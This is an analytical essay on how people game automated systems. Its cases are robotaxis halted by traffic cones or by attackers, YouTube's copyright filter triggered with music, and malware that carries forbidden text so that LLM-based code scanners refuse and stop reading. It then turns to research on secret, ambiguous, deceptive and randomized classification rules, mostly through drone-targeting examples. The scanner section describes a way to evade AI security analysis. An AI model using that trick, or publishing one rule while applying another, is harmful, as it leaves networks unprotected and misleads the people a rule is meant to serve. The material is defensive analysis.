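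In *Collateral Legitimacy*, Kwai Pun (2026) extends the criticism to targeting software and argues that talk of shields, proportionality assessments and algorithms often serves to justify civilian deaths after the fact. A program that labelled people as "shields" and gave them less weight would make this easier. It would have to infer a militia's intent from the positions of people and weapons, which are the same whether the militia herded a family into a building or moved in below a family already living there.

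## Civilian AI systems whose caution was turned against them

Robotaxis are the best-documented civilian example of triggering. A man can stop one by standing in front of it himself, whereas a militia has to put people next to a depot before an enemy will hold its fire. There are good figures on how many injuries the robotaxis' careful driving prevents. There is much less evidence on AI code scanners and copyright filters.

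### Traffic cones

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a robotaxi. Waymo and Cruise were running driverless cars in the city, and California's regulator was about to vote on letting them expand. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and told its followers to target empty ones. An organiser told Wyoming Public Media (2023) that the group liked the image of a car worth billions in investment "disabled by a common traffic cone".

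The complaint had some basis. The city's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents involving the cars since May 2022, and that some cars had blocked fire engines. Cruise said the pranks had little impact on its fleet but warned that they could cause congestion.

Traffic cones could still trap driverless cars in 2026. Since Waymo began service in Denver that September, a man in a Toyota Corolla has repeatedly stopped in front of its cars, set cones around them so that they can't leave, and thrown eggs at them. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police put the number of incidents at around 30. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the software treats cones as marking areas the car may not enter. Waymo put its total cost at roughly $2,000, or less than $70 an incident.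 The district attorney's office declined to press charges because the cars were not damaged.

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that in May his car drove through the cones of a real construction zone on Highway 101 and then sped up. Waymo suspended all its freeway service that month because of trouble in construction zones. The two failures may have different causes, but software that obeyed cones more strictly would protect road crews better and would also be more likely to obey cones like the Denver man's.

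### Passengers who could not leave

Safe Street Rebel targeted empty cars, but other people have stopped cars to harass the passengers. In September 2024, a man stepped in front of a Waymo carrying a woman named Amina in San Francisco. A second man joined him, and they asked for her number while the car stood still, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*. She was one of four passengers who described harassment or threats to The Washington Post for *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, published that December.

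The most serious case with a police report happened in January 2026. Doug Fulop and two other people were riding through San Francisco in a self-driving Waymo when a man began screaming at the car, punched its windows, tried to lift it and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, reprinted from the New York Times, explains that they were stuck because the car stops moving if a person is nearby. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support staff said they would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him. He moved away from the car, and it drove off.

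In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in the city's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson spent about ten minutes unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Waymo later refused to give him its video of the attack.

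Support staff can have the car pull over or change its destination, as passengers can through the app. In 2024, a Waymo spokesman told The Washington Post that staff could not change the specific route the car takes. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has studied self-driving cars for decades, told the newspaper that passengers cannot order the car to break the rules of the road, for instance by driving at someone in self-defence.

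Better sensors would not have freed Fulop, because the car correctly detected his attacker, who was a real person, like the man in the warehouse aisle. To have the car treat attackers differently, Waymo would need software or staff that could tell an attacker from someone banging on the window because a child has fallen behind the car.

Waiting is not always the worse choice. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo and banged on its windows for about five minutes. Its passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, told the New York Times that he had felt safe because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Amina also still preferred Waymo to a ride with a human driver.

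This evidence is anecdotal, though video or police records support some of it well. Waymo called such incidents "extremely rare" in 2024 and the January attack a "rare occurrence", but neither phrase gives a rate. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025. If people had trapped a passenger on one ride in 100,000, there would have been 150 such incidents that year, and Waymo could still fairly have called them rare.

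### Injuries that careful driving prevents

The benefits are much better measured. Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have been in the same areas. They were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have been in about 93, a reduction of 93 percent.

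The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has checked Waymo's account of its own safety. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a human driver to have reported. The institute found 68 percent fewer crashes than among human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost exactly the same as Waymo's. In San Francisco, where most of the reported harassment took place, the reduction in all crashes was only 35 percent.

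*Rise of the machines* found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, so Waymos' readiness to stop does not appear to shift the danger to the drivers behind them. Westword reported in August 2026 that two of the three fatal collisions involving Waymos began when a human driver struck an empty one from behind. One of those Waymos was stopped in stationary traffic and the other was slowing to turn into a car park, so neither collision is evidence of needless caution.

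None of these numbers measures the effect of the rule about stopping for people on its own. A robotaxi also never drives drunk or falls asleep, which must account for part of the difference. The pedestrian figure, about one injury crash avoided for every three million miles, comes closest to measuring what the rule is for. If Waymo had let its staff drive away from people who stand close to the car, and this had lost a tenth of the benefit, about nine more crashes would have injured pedestrians over the same 271 million miles, but an unknown number of passengers would have got away some minutes sooner.

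The rule seems worth keeping on present evidence, since none of these accounts mentions attackers injuring a passenger. But crash statistics don't include Watson's ten minutes, and Fulop thought his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hammering on one window. One death inside a stopped car would make the comparison much closer. Waymo could also look for responses between standing still and driving at somebody, such as sounding the horn or backing away.

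### Code scanners that stop reading

Security companies increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read suspicious files and judge whether they are malicious. Developers train these models to refuse to discuss certain dangerous topics. In 2026 malware authors began adding text on those topics to their files, hoping a model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to one example in June. In August the security company ESET reported another, which a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine.

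These findings show what the attackers intended, but not that they succeeded. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report names a model or product that the trick has defeated. The trick doesn't affect conventional scanners, which search for known patterns or watch how a program behaves, because they have no forbidden topics. In a small test described in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), inert text of this sort did not stop a leading model in any of seven trials, though another kind of planted material did make it refuse. If the trick worked perfectly, however, there might be no report of it, because nobody would have looked at the file again.

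Attackers have reason to keep trying, because refusals often depend on wording. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared how often models refused routine biology tasks and tasks written to test their safeguards. Models that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which LatchBio attributes to surface text. The tests did not involve malware, but if code scanners react similarly, an attacker would only need to include words that trigger a refusal.

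Defenders respond by treating a refusal as an unfinished check rather than a pass. ESET advises that missing output must trigger further checks, and that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Suppose a company's scanner reads 10,000 files a day and refuses 20 of them. If its software lets through every file the scanner has not flagged, those 20 enter unchecked, and any attacker who can provoke a refusal can get past the scanner. If the software instead holds them for a conventional scanner and, where doubt remains, a human analyst, the planted text only delays the files.

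The delay can also help the attacker. He could send 2,000 harmless files containing the same text, and the analysts would have a hundred times as many files to clear while his real attack waited in the queue or went in by another route. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards steps that need human review and then exploit the slow response. Blocking every refused file would shorten the queue, but a saboteur could then get a legitimate program blocked by slipping forbidden text into it.

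Even so, the scanner's operators have an easier problem than Waymo. A model that reads a passage about weapons to classify the file containing it doesn't teach anyone to build them, so its operators can narrow or bypass the refusal for this task without exposing the public to the harm the refusal is meant to prevent. Waymo can't make the equivalent change, because the man in front of the car is one of the people its rule exists to protect.

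### Music as a shield against cameras

People can use copyright filters to interfere with someone else's video. YouTube's system, Content ID, compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, pays the copyright owner the video's advertising revenue, or only tracks its views, depending on the owner's settings.

In 2021 a sheriff's officer outside a courthouse in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song on his phone while activists filmed him. He told them they could record as much as they liked, but he knew the video could not go on YouTube. They posted it there anyway, and it was still up when news outlets around the world covered the story. Earlier that year a police officer in Beverly Hills had played a song by the band Sublime to an activist who was livestreaming their conversation on Instagram.

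The song was really playing in Oakland, so a filter that matched it would have made no error, just as Fulop's car made none. The officer's plan failed, but one failure is little evidence of how often the method works. The Oakland video became famous because people could watch it. Successful uses are probably reported less often, because someone whose recording disappears within minutes has much less to show a reporter.

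### Who gains, who pays and who can change the rule

| Case | Who gains | Who pays | What the trigger costs | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones around a robotaxi | Protesters, or a man with a grudge | Waymo, and traffic behind the car | A cone, which he can reuse | Cones still worked in November 2026 |
| A person beside a robotaxi | Harassers and attackers | The passengers | Nothing, apart from a small risk of arrest | No change reported between 2024 and May 2026 |
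| Forbidden text in malware | The attacker | The owner of the network | A few lines of text | Defenders advised further checks within months; nobody has counted how many companies made them |
| Copyrighted music | The person on camera | Whoever is filming, and the public | A phone and a song | No change reported after the 2021 cases |

In every row, the trigger takes so little effort that making it harder to use would be difficult. In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification, the burden of gaming a rule deters most people, but here the only substantial deterrent is punishment. The Denver prosecutors declined to impose any, and police in San Francisco recorded the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief".

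The operators also differ in how much of the harm they bear themselves. A company that lets malware through its own scanner loses its own data, so it has a strong reason to change what happens after a refusal, and it can do so without retraining the model. Waymo's bill for 30 incidents in Denver would barely cover an engineer's pay for a week. Passengers suffered the worst of the harm in San Francisco, and they can put pressure on the company mainly by switching to other services. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time after the attack, and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening when someone threatens its riders.

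## Whether to keep the criteria secret or publish them

Waymo couldn't hide that its cars stop for people, because anyone can find out by stepping off the kerb. Tax offices, banks and armies run systems that are harder to test, so they can choose how much to reveal, and many reveal as little as possible.

### The case for secrecy

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collect the reasons officials and companies give for secrecy, then dispute many of them. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and hides both the formula and the scores. People who knew their returns were unlikely to be audited could cheat more safely. Card companies hide their fraud checks and often change them. A thief may guess that the software checks the size of his purchases, but he doesn't know which amounts it will flag. An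 FBI official argued in an affidavit that even discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment in court would help suspects develop countermeasures. The legal scholar William Stuntz thought there was "something deeply crazy" about debating police tactics in public while terrorists listen.

Armies classify their rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may open fire, for much the same reason. A militia that knows how many civilian deaths a commander will accept can gather just enough civilians around its depot to prevent a strike. If it has to guess the limit and guesses too low, the strike goes ahead and those people die, so part of what the attacker gains by hiding the limit comes at the price of civilian lives.

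Keeping the criteria secret can help a great deal against disguises. In the drone example, a threshold of 0.6 separated the 40 medical vehicles from the 80 hostile ones perfectly until the hostile crews learned it and twenty of their vehicles got through. No crew would find it worthwhile to raise its vehicle's score by more than 0.15. If the crews know only that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and think every value equally likely, raising a score by 0.1 improves a vehicle's chance of being spared by at most 25 percentage points. The effort, however, cancels out two thirds of the value of being spared. No disguise is then worthwhile, so the drone can keep its threshold at 0.6 and make no mistakes. The same is true whenever the range of plausible thresholds is wider than 0.15.

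That advantage can disappear quickly. The enemy sends out an unmanned truck disguised to score 0.7, then another disguised to score 0.6, and the drone spares both. The threshold must now lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the same twenty crews disguise their vehicles as if the army had published it. A real militia would need more than two trials, because it can't read its trucks' scores. Secrets also leak, as the Pentagon's looser limits on civilian deaths did within months. And a driver who doesn't care what his disguise costs will make it as good as he can, whatever he knows about the threshold.

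### The case for publication

Secrecy also protects bad rules. A rule that relies on a poor indicator is easier to game, so its designer has a sincere reason to hide it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that hiding the rule also hides how poor the indicator is, which gives the designer a less respectable reason for secrecy. For example, an army whose drones overlook one red cross in five could truthfully say that publishing this would help the enemy, but secrecy would also spare the army embarrassment.

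Outsiders can find faults the designer missed, which is why Galliott and Scholz wanted open code. If an aid organisation knew that a drone relied on an infrared camera, it could warn medics that an ordinary painted cross might not show up.

Publishing the rule also lets the designer know what people are responding to, instead of having to guess what they believe about it. Still, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) accepts that an entirely honest designer has strong incentives against transparency, and proposes to measure how much worse off it would make him.

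*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to limit how large the loss of accuracy from publishing a rule could be, before revealing anything. The designer compares the accuracy of the best hidden rule if nobody games it with that of the best published rule after everyone has responded. The true loss can't be larger than the difference, because people will game the hidden rule to some extent too. In the drone example, the best hidden rule makes no mistakes and the best published one makes 15 if both kinds of error count equally, so publishing the threshold adds at most 15 errors. The calculation requires a good estimate of how hard it is for people to game the rule, which a lender can get by experiment but an army usually can't. The alternative is to reveal the rule to a few people and watch what happens, but it may leak to everyone else.

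### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a lender that builds a classifier to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. Applicants try to work it out from what happened to people they know. If *f* is the lender's classifier and *f̂* is an applicant's estimate of it, the price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here err(*f*, *f̂*) is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimates of the classifier, and err(*f*, *f*) is its error rate when they respond to the real one. If the first rate is higher, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the classifier.

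In one of their simulations, small misunderstandings lead to large errors. Applicants' scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, everyone above zero is qualified, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2. A lender who expects this sets the cutoff at about 2, which only qualified applicants can reach. Nearly half the population starts between 0 and 2 and has to raise their scores to reach the cutoff. An applicant who thinks the cutoff is 1.95 stops there, and the lender rejects her. When each applicant had seen only a handful of earlier decisions, keeping the criteria secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. After about a hundred decisions, secrecy still added about 30 points, although the applicants' estimates were by then almost exactly right.

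Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website, to simulate how applicants would alter six features, such as their available credit, when facing a lender that used Hardt and colleagues' method. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. When information was scarce, the hidden classifier rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a published one would have approved. People with few contacts did worst. One woman in the simulation would have got her loan by changing nothing, but the lender had refused nearly all her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and was turned down.

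Opacity doesn't always increase a classifier's errors. Ghalme and colleagues proved that it can only turn acceptances into rejections. It therefore hurts the lender if most of the people rejected because of it are qualified, and helps if most are not. Since a good published classifier accepts few unqualified people, opacity must increase errors once the share of applicants affected is more than twice that classifier's error rate.

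Whether this argument applies to war depends on who has to adapt. The medical crews in the drone example can't raise their scores, so hiding the threshold affects only hostile vehicles. At a threshold of 0.6, 20 hostile vehicles pass if the threshold is published, but they are kept out for as long as it stays secret. The price of opacity is therefore −20/120, or about −17 percentage points.

The surrender case is more like the loan case. A soldier has to signal surrender in a way the drone will recognise, perhaps by putting his rifle down and stepping away from it. If the software requires three metres and he thinks two are enough, he is in the same position as the loan applicant who stopped at 1.95. He also has less to guide him than she did, because he has probably never seen anyone surrender to a drone. Keeping the rule secret is likely to make the drone reject many sincere surrenders,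 whatever its effect on impostors.

### Rules that change without notice

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* examines a designer who classifies people one at a time and corrects the rule after mistakes. People know the earlier rules but not the current one, and they respond to a weighted average of those they know. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. People with a γ near 0 respond almost entirely to the latest rule they know, while those with a γ near 1 are still influenced by very old ones.

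The paper proves that in the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in some situations and by *k*ᵢₙ in others. Here *k*ᵢₙ is the largest number of different appearances that people can turn into a single appearance, including that appearance itself.

Suppose drones have long accepted raised arms as surrender, and their engineers switch to kneeling without telling anyone. Every soldier can do either. If γ is 0.9, the old rule loses a tenth of its weight with each encounter, so the drones wrongly deny protection to seven soldiers before kneeling looks like the better choice. If γ is 0.99, the number is 69. Announcing the change would have prevented all of these errors.

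The other factor comes from lost information. For example, there might be three kinds of vehicle, only one of them medical, that their crews can all hide under the same tarpaulin, which makes *k*ᵢₙ four. The engineers don't know which kind is medical, and for now the drone spares nothing. If the crews know that it spares nothing, they have no reason to use the tarpaulin, so when the drone wrongly attacks a medical vehicle, the engineers see which kind it was. If the crews are guessing, they may all use the tarpaulin. The engineers then learn that the drone attacked a medical vehicle but not which kind it was, so they can repeat the mistake. This factor also appears under full publication if people change their appearance even when nothing they do can help.

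These are worst-case results for a designer who doesn't randomize. They also assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect, that the designer hears about every mistake, and that people eventually learn each rule he has used. An army meets few of these conditions. But the example of the seven soldiers requires only that people act on old information, as soldiers in a trench normally do. The model's assumption that the others hear about each failed surrender is, if anything, too optimistic.

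The paper also describes a cautious method for a designer who hides his rule. He accepts anyone whom at least one of the remaining candidate rules would accept, and discards a rule once it has let in someone unqualified. With ten candidates, one of them perfect, he will make at most nine wrongful acceptances and nine wrongful rejections, however long people's memories are. A drone built this way would spare a soldier if any remaining definition of surrender fitted him. This leniency seems right when people can't know the rule, although the army would discover each bad definition only by sparing somebody who then went on fighting.

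### When disclosure allows gaming

Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the danger of disclosure by treating it as all or nothing. They would examine each indicator separately, asking whether it closely tracks what the decision is about, whether people can easily alter it, and whether the decision will be wrong if they do. An employer who prefers tall people for stacking shelves can safely say so, because applicants can't make themselves taller. A borrower who learns that punctual payment counts may start paying on time purely to improve his score, but he also becomes a better risk, so the bank makes no mistake by lending to him.

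| Indicator | How closely it tracks protected status | What it costs an adversary to alter | Whether altering it causes a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross emblem | Loosely, unless someone checks who displays it | A tin of paint | Yes on a rocket truck, no on an ambulance that lacked one |
| Raised hands | Well if the soldier is sincere | Almost nothing | Only if he means to go on fighting |
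| A hospital's location | Closely, if the list is up to date | A great deal to move a hospital, little to add a false entry to an unchecked list | Yes for a false entry, no if a militia moves in next door |

The emblem does badly on every count, so a machine that relied on it alone would be easy to game. Raised hands are even easier to fake, but a soldier can change his status by actually surrendering. If he learns what a drone will accept and then sincerely gives up, he resembles the borrower who started paying on time. Publishing the gesture could therefore lead to surrenders that would not otherwise have happened.

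The test works for feigning but reveals little about shielding, as the hospital example shows. A militia can't easily move the hospital, so its location looks safe to publish, but the militia can move its rocket launcher into the courtyard. The drone's decision about the hospital is still correct, so a test that looks for wrong decisions doesn't detect the gaming. In practice, an army can't hide that it avoids hospitals anyway.

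The same is true of most protected categories, because the laws of war are public. Cofone and Strandburg observe that when an indicator is obviously relevant, people already know it counts, and only details about how it counts can help them cheat. An army can hide only how its machines recognise protected status, such as which sensor they use and what threshold they apply.

Protected people can use some of these details and not others. A medic who learns that drones look for heat can add a marker that shows up in infrared, but learning that the threshold is 0.6 doesn't help her do anything more. An impostor can use both facts. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the threshold than for the sensor, and weakest for anything a person must do to surrender.

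Cofone and Strandburg are less concerned about disclosure when a classifier is complicated. They argue that a designer can often list the features it uses without giving their weights, because an applicant would have to change many features in the right combination to benefit. They were writing about loans, jobs and parole, where much of the data comes from records that the applicant can't edit. But a drone's camera records whatever the enemy puts in front of it, and the turtle that Google's classifier misclassified as a rifle shows that one printed pattern can be enough to fool a system. Cofone and Strandburg also consider it too expensive in most settings to swamp a system with false alarms, but cheap decoys make that a realistic tactic in war.

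One of their recommendations applies well to military drones. A designer should normally publish what the algorithm predicts, since the people it classifies can't change that. An algorithm for parole decisions may predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again rather than whether he will commit a violent crime, and the public ought to know which prediction judges are relying on. An army could likewise say whether somebody had inspected the "medical" vehicles in its training data or an analyst had labelled them from a photograph. The enemy would learn little from this, but outsiders would better understand what the drone's reported accuracy means.

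### Announcing several possible rules

A designer can also disclose the criteria truthfully but only in part. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a designer who announces a set of possible rules, which must include the one the designer privately uses. They give the example of a firm that says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at both have nothing to worry about, while those good at only one have to study the other or risk failing.

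They assume that people are cautious and will change their features only if the change guarantees success under every rule in the set. On artificial data with simulated users, a classifier trained without regard to gaming was right 62.9 percent of the time, and the best single published rule was right 88.4 percent of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent. Ambiguity also improved accuracy on American employment data, but only up to a point. A designer could easily create too much ambiguity by truthfully announcing that he will use either a certain rule or its exact opposite, in which case cautious people would do nothing.

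Part of the gain from ambiguity would not carry over to ambulances. In the artificial data, no single straight line could separate the qualified from the unqualified. Ambiguity overcame this because some qualified people could move to satisfy all the announced rules and did so, while unqualified people could not and stayed put. Medical crews who have already done everything they can will not move, so for them ambiguity helps only by discouraging impostors.

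Hikri and Rosenfeld also show that ambiguity about the threshold alone makes gaming less attractive but can't raise accuracy above what the designer would achieve if nobody gamed the rule. In the drone example, the rule would be perfectly accurate without gaming, so ambiguity would be enough. Suppose the army announces that its threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.75, and uses 0.60. A cautious hostile crew has to aim for 0.75, which isn't worth it. The drone then spares all forty medical vehicles and no hostile ones.

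But if 0.60 is obviously the best choice for the army, hostile crews will guess that it is the real threshold and aim for it, and the twenty impostors will return. The army could prevent this only by sometimes using the higher values, or by choosing among them at random, and either would wrongly deny protection to some ambulances.

Ambiguity about which check the drone will make is harder for an impostor to resolve. Suppose the drone may look for the emblem, a transponder code or an entry in a list of notified journeys, and faking each one costs 40 percent of the value of being spared. An impostor would fake the emblem if he knew that nothing else mattered. If he doesn't know, he has to fake all three to be certain of passing, at 120 percent of the value, so a cautious impostor gives up. But a gambler who thinks there is an even chance that the drone looks only for the emblem may fake that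 alone, because spending 40 percent for a 50 percent chance leaves him ahead on average. Militias that send out unmanned trucks or volunteers for suicide attacks are more like the gambler. The ambiguity also exposes a real ambulance with a broken transponder to a risk it would not face if the drone made a single published check for the emblem.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues, in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, also recommend announcing a set of candidates, here the fairness requirements that a lender or employer may have imposed on its classifier. They argue that advantaged applicants exploit a public requirement, and they prove that hiding it makes the classifier accept fewer qualified people. Under their scheme, applicants apply repeatedly and learn from the results, and Lv and colleagues prove that the applicants' beliefs converge on the real requirement. The researchers count this as a success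 because it helps qualified applicants direct their efforts. An enemy who kept sending test vehicles would slowly learn an army's secret in the same way.

### Publishing one rule and using another

The army in the drone example could get the same result by lying, announcing a threshold of 0.75 while using 0.60. No hostile crew would bother with a disguise, and the drone would spare every medical vehicle, whereas an honest threshold of 0.75 would leave fifteen of them unprotected.

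*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that the temptation is general. It separates the model an institution publishes from the model it uses, as when an airline shows one price on comparison sites and charges another on its own. An institution that may choose the two separately can never do worse than an honest one, because it could always choose the same model for both. With a suitably curved loss function, it does strictly better whenever the best honest model is unstable. A model is unstable if the institution would want a different one after seeing how people responded to it, as it would with the threshold of 0.75.

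In a reworked version of the coin example, where the coin's bias shifts towards the forecast, the best honest forecast is 0.25, which gives an average squared error of 0.20. A dishonest forecaster announces 1, the highest value allowed, which pushes the bias from its natural 0.2 up to 0.3. He privately predicts 0.3, and his error falls to 0.16. Deceptive institutions also did better than honest ones in experiments with simulated prices and real credit records.

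Customers may eventually notice the deception, so Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues added a "deception cost" that grows with the distance between the two models. It gave little protection when the institution set the penalty itself. A small penalty left most of the deception in place and a large one removed the benefit, so the institution had an incentive to choose a small one. They conclude that regulators have to impose the limit. They leave to later work the case where people query the system repeatedly and learn how it really behaves. That case matters most in war, because an enemy that sees a drone spare a vehicle scoring 0.65 will stop believing the announced threshold of 0.75.

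With the lie about the threshold, the drone at least spares more vehicles than the army promised. The lie still does harm if medical crews believe it. The fifteen crews whose vehicles score between 0.60 and 0.75 would think they had no protection, and some might leave wounded people where they were.

A lie in the other direction is far worse. If an army announced a gesture of surrender that its drones would ignore, intending to kill whoever used it, it would be committing perfidy, because it would be inviting trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. An army that tightens its real criteria and leaves the old ones on its website puts soldiers in the same danger, even if it doesn't mean to. In either case, the survivors would have good reason to keep their rifles the next time, including when they faced an army whose published rule was true.

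## The case for randomizing

A designer can discourage impostors without hiding the rule or lying about it by announcing that the system chooses its checks at random. Suppose an army announces that its drone will toss a coin to pick one of two checks for each vehicle. An impostor can fake what one of the checks looks for, but the disguise takes resources worth 60 percent of the value of being spared. If the drone always made that check, he would come out ahead by 40 percent of that value. With the coin toss, the disguise works only half the time, so its average benefit is 50 percent and he does better to leave his truck as it is. A spy can't tell him which check to expect, because the drone doesn't pick one until the vehicle is in front of it. He also doesn't have to guess the odds, as he would if he knew only that several rules were possible.

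### How a lottery can beat every fixed rule

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied rules that accept each applicant with a published probability. In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half the value of being accepted. If the designer accepts only those who score 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score to 2, so the designer accepts everyone and is right half the time. Accepting or rejecting everyone from the start does no better.

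Now suppose the designer accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1. An unqualified applicant who raised her score from 1 to 2 would increase her chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 percent, but that gain doesn't outweigh the effort, so she stays at 1. The designer judges all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones correctly, or 75 percent in total.

This lottery never rejects a qualified applicant. It removes the reason to cheat by giving unqualified applicants a chance of acceptance without cheating. A drone that worked the same way would spare every vehicle marked as an ambulance and a random half of the enemy's ordinary trucks. This would be lawful, because an army doesn't have to attack every lawful target. Few commanders would like it, but under the fixed rule in the example, the enemy would mark all its trucks with a red cross and they would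 all get through.

Braverman and Garg also looked at efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend on changing their features. They proved that, for a single feature and under mild assumptions about costs, some lottery that maximizes efficiency makes honesty everyone's best response. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of accepting someone with feature *x*, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of changing *x* to *x*′, such a lottery satisfies

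*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *c*(*x*, *x*′)

for every possible change, so nobody can gain more than the change costs.

The proof starts from any lottery *f*. Someone who games it by moving from *x* to *y* ends up with *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), the new chance of acceptance minus the cost of moving. The designer can replace *f* with a lottery that gives each person the best result they could have reached under *f*, without the move. Unqualified people then have no better chance of acceptance than before, and qualified people save at least as much in effort as they lose in acceptance. The result can fail if the designer cares less about qualified people's effort than about accuracy.

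A designer who cares only about accuracy may even want qualified people to raise their scores. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, the designer rejects some qualified applicants so that they will make the effort to get a higher score, which unqualified applicants don't find worthwhile. His decisions are correct about 97 percent of the time, but a wounded soldier in the position of those qualified applicants could not make that effort.

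The designer also has a reason to abandon his lottery once it works. In the 75 percent example, everyone is now honest, so he could reject everyone who scores 1 and be right every time, until applicants noticed. Braverman and Garg proved that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation, at least under their assumptions about costs. They suggest giving the designer noisier data, because he can't return to a sharp rule without precise data. That might suit university admissions, but a drone with a deliberately blurred camera would also miss real red crosses. Having outsiders audit the draws would be better for a drone.

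### Drawing between two classifiers

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2026) extended the idea to any number of features and any kind of classifier. In their game, the designer publishes two classifiers and randomly picks one for each decision. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so satisfying only one of the two classifiers is worth 1 on average. Geary and Gouk identified three ways this reduces gaming.

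| Effect | Whom it concerns | Facing a fixed classifier | Facing the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | People who can satisfy either classifier, one of them for less than 1, but for whom satisfying both costs too much | They game it and get in | They game one and get in half the time |
| Deterrence | People for whom satisfying one classifier costs between 1 and 2, and both at least 2 | They game it and get in | They do nothing and stay out |
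| Settling | People who already satisfy one classifier, and for whom satisfying both costs at least 1 | They game the one they fail, if that costs less than 2 | They do nothing and get in half the time |

All three effects hit qualified people as hard as unqualified ones. A qualified applicant who would have spent 1.5 to satisfy a single classifier also gives up when she faces the draw. If the two classifiers are equally good and no fixed classifier is better, the draw beats them both exactly when

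β(dilution) + β(deterrence) + β(settling) > 0

where β(group) is the share of the population that is in the group and unqualified, minus the share that is in it and qualified. People who would have gamed either classifier but do nothing against the draw count twice.

According to the proof, choosing a classifier at random can harm a qualified person only if at least one of the classifiers would reject her as she is. So if every real ambulance passes both checks without changing anything, choosing between the checks at random doesn't harm the ambulances. It should also be hard to fool both checks with the same trick. For example, red paint may fool an ordinary camera that looks for the emblem, but not an infrared camera that looks for a heat marker.

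Geary and Gouk tested choosing between classifiers at random, using data on card transactions, credit histories and house prices. Their classifiers were decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. They simulated gaming by computing everyone's best response. For each dataset, they compared the best single tree with the best of 2,000 random pairs. Across the levels of gaming difficulty they tested, the pair's largest gain in accuracy was 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on credit and 15 on houses. Drawing from more than two trees added little and sometimes made the results worse.

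The advantage appeared only when changing one's features was moderately hard. If it is very hard, nobody games either rule, and if it is very easy, everyone satisfies both trees and accuracy falls to that of a coin toss. This limits how much a random draw can reduce faked surrender. Raising one's hands and kneeling both take almost no effort, so a soldier who means to go on fighting could do both.

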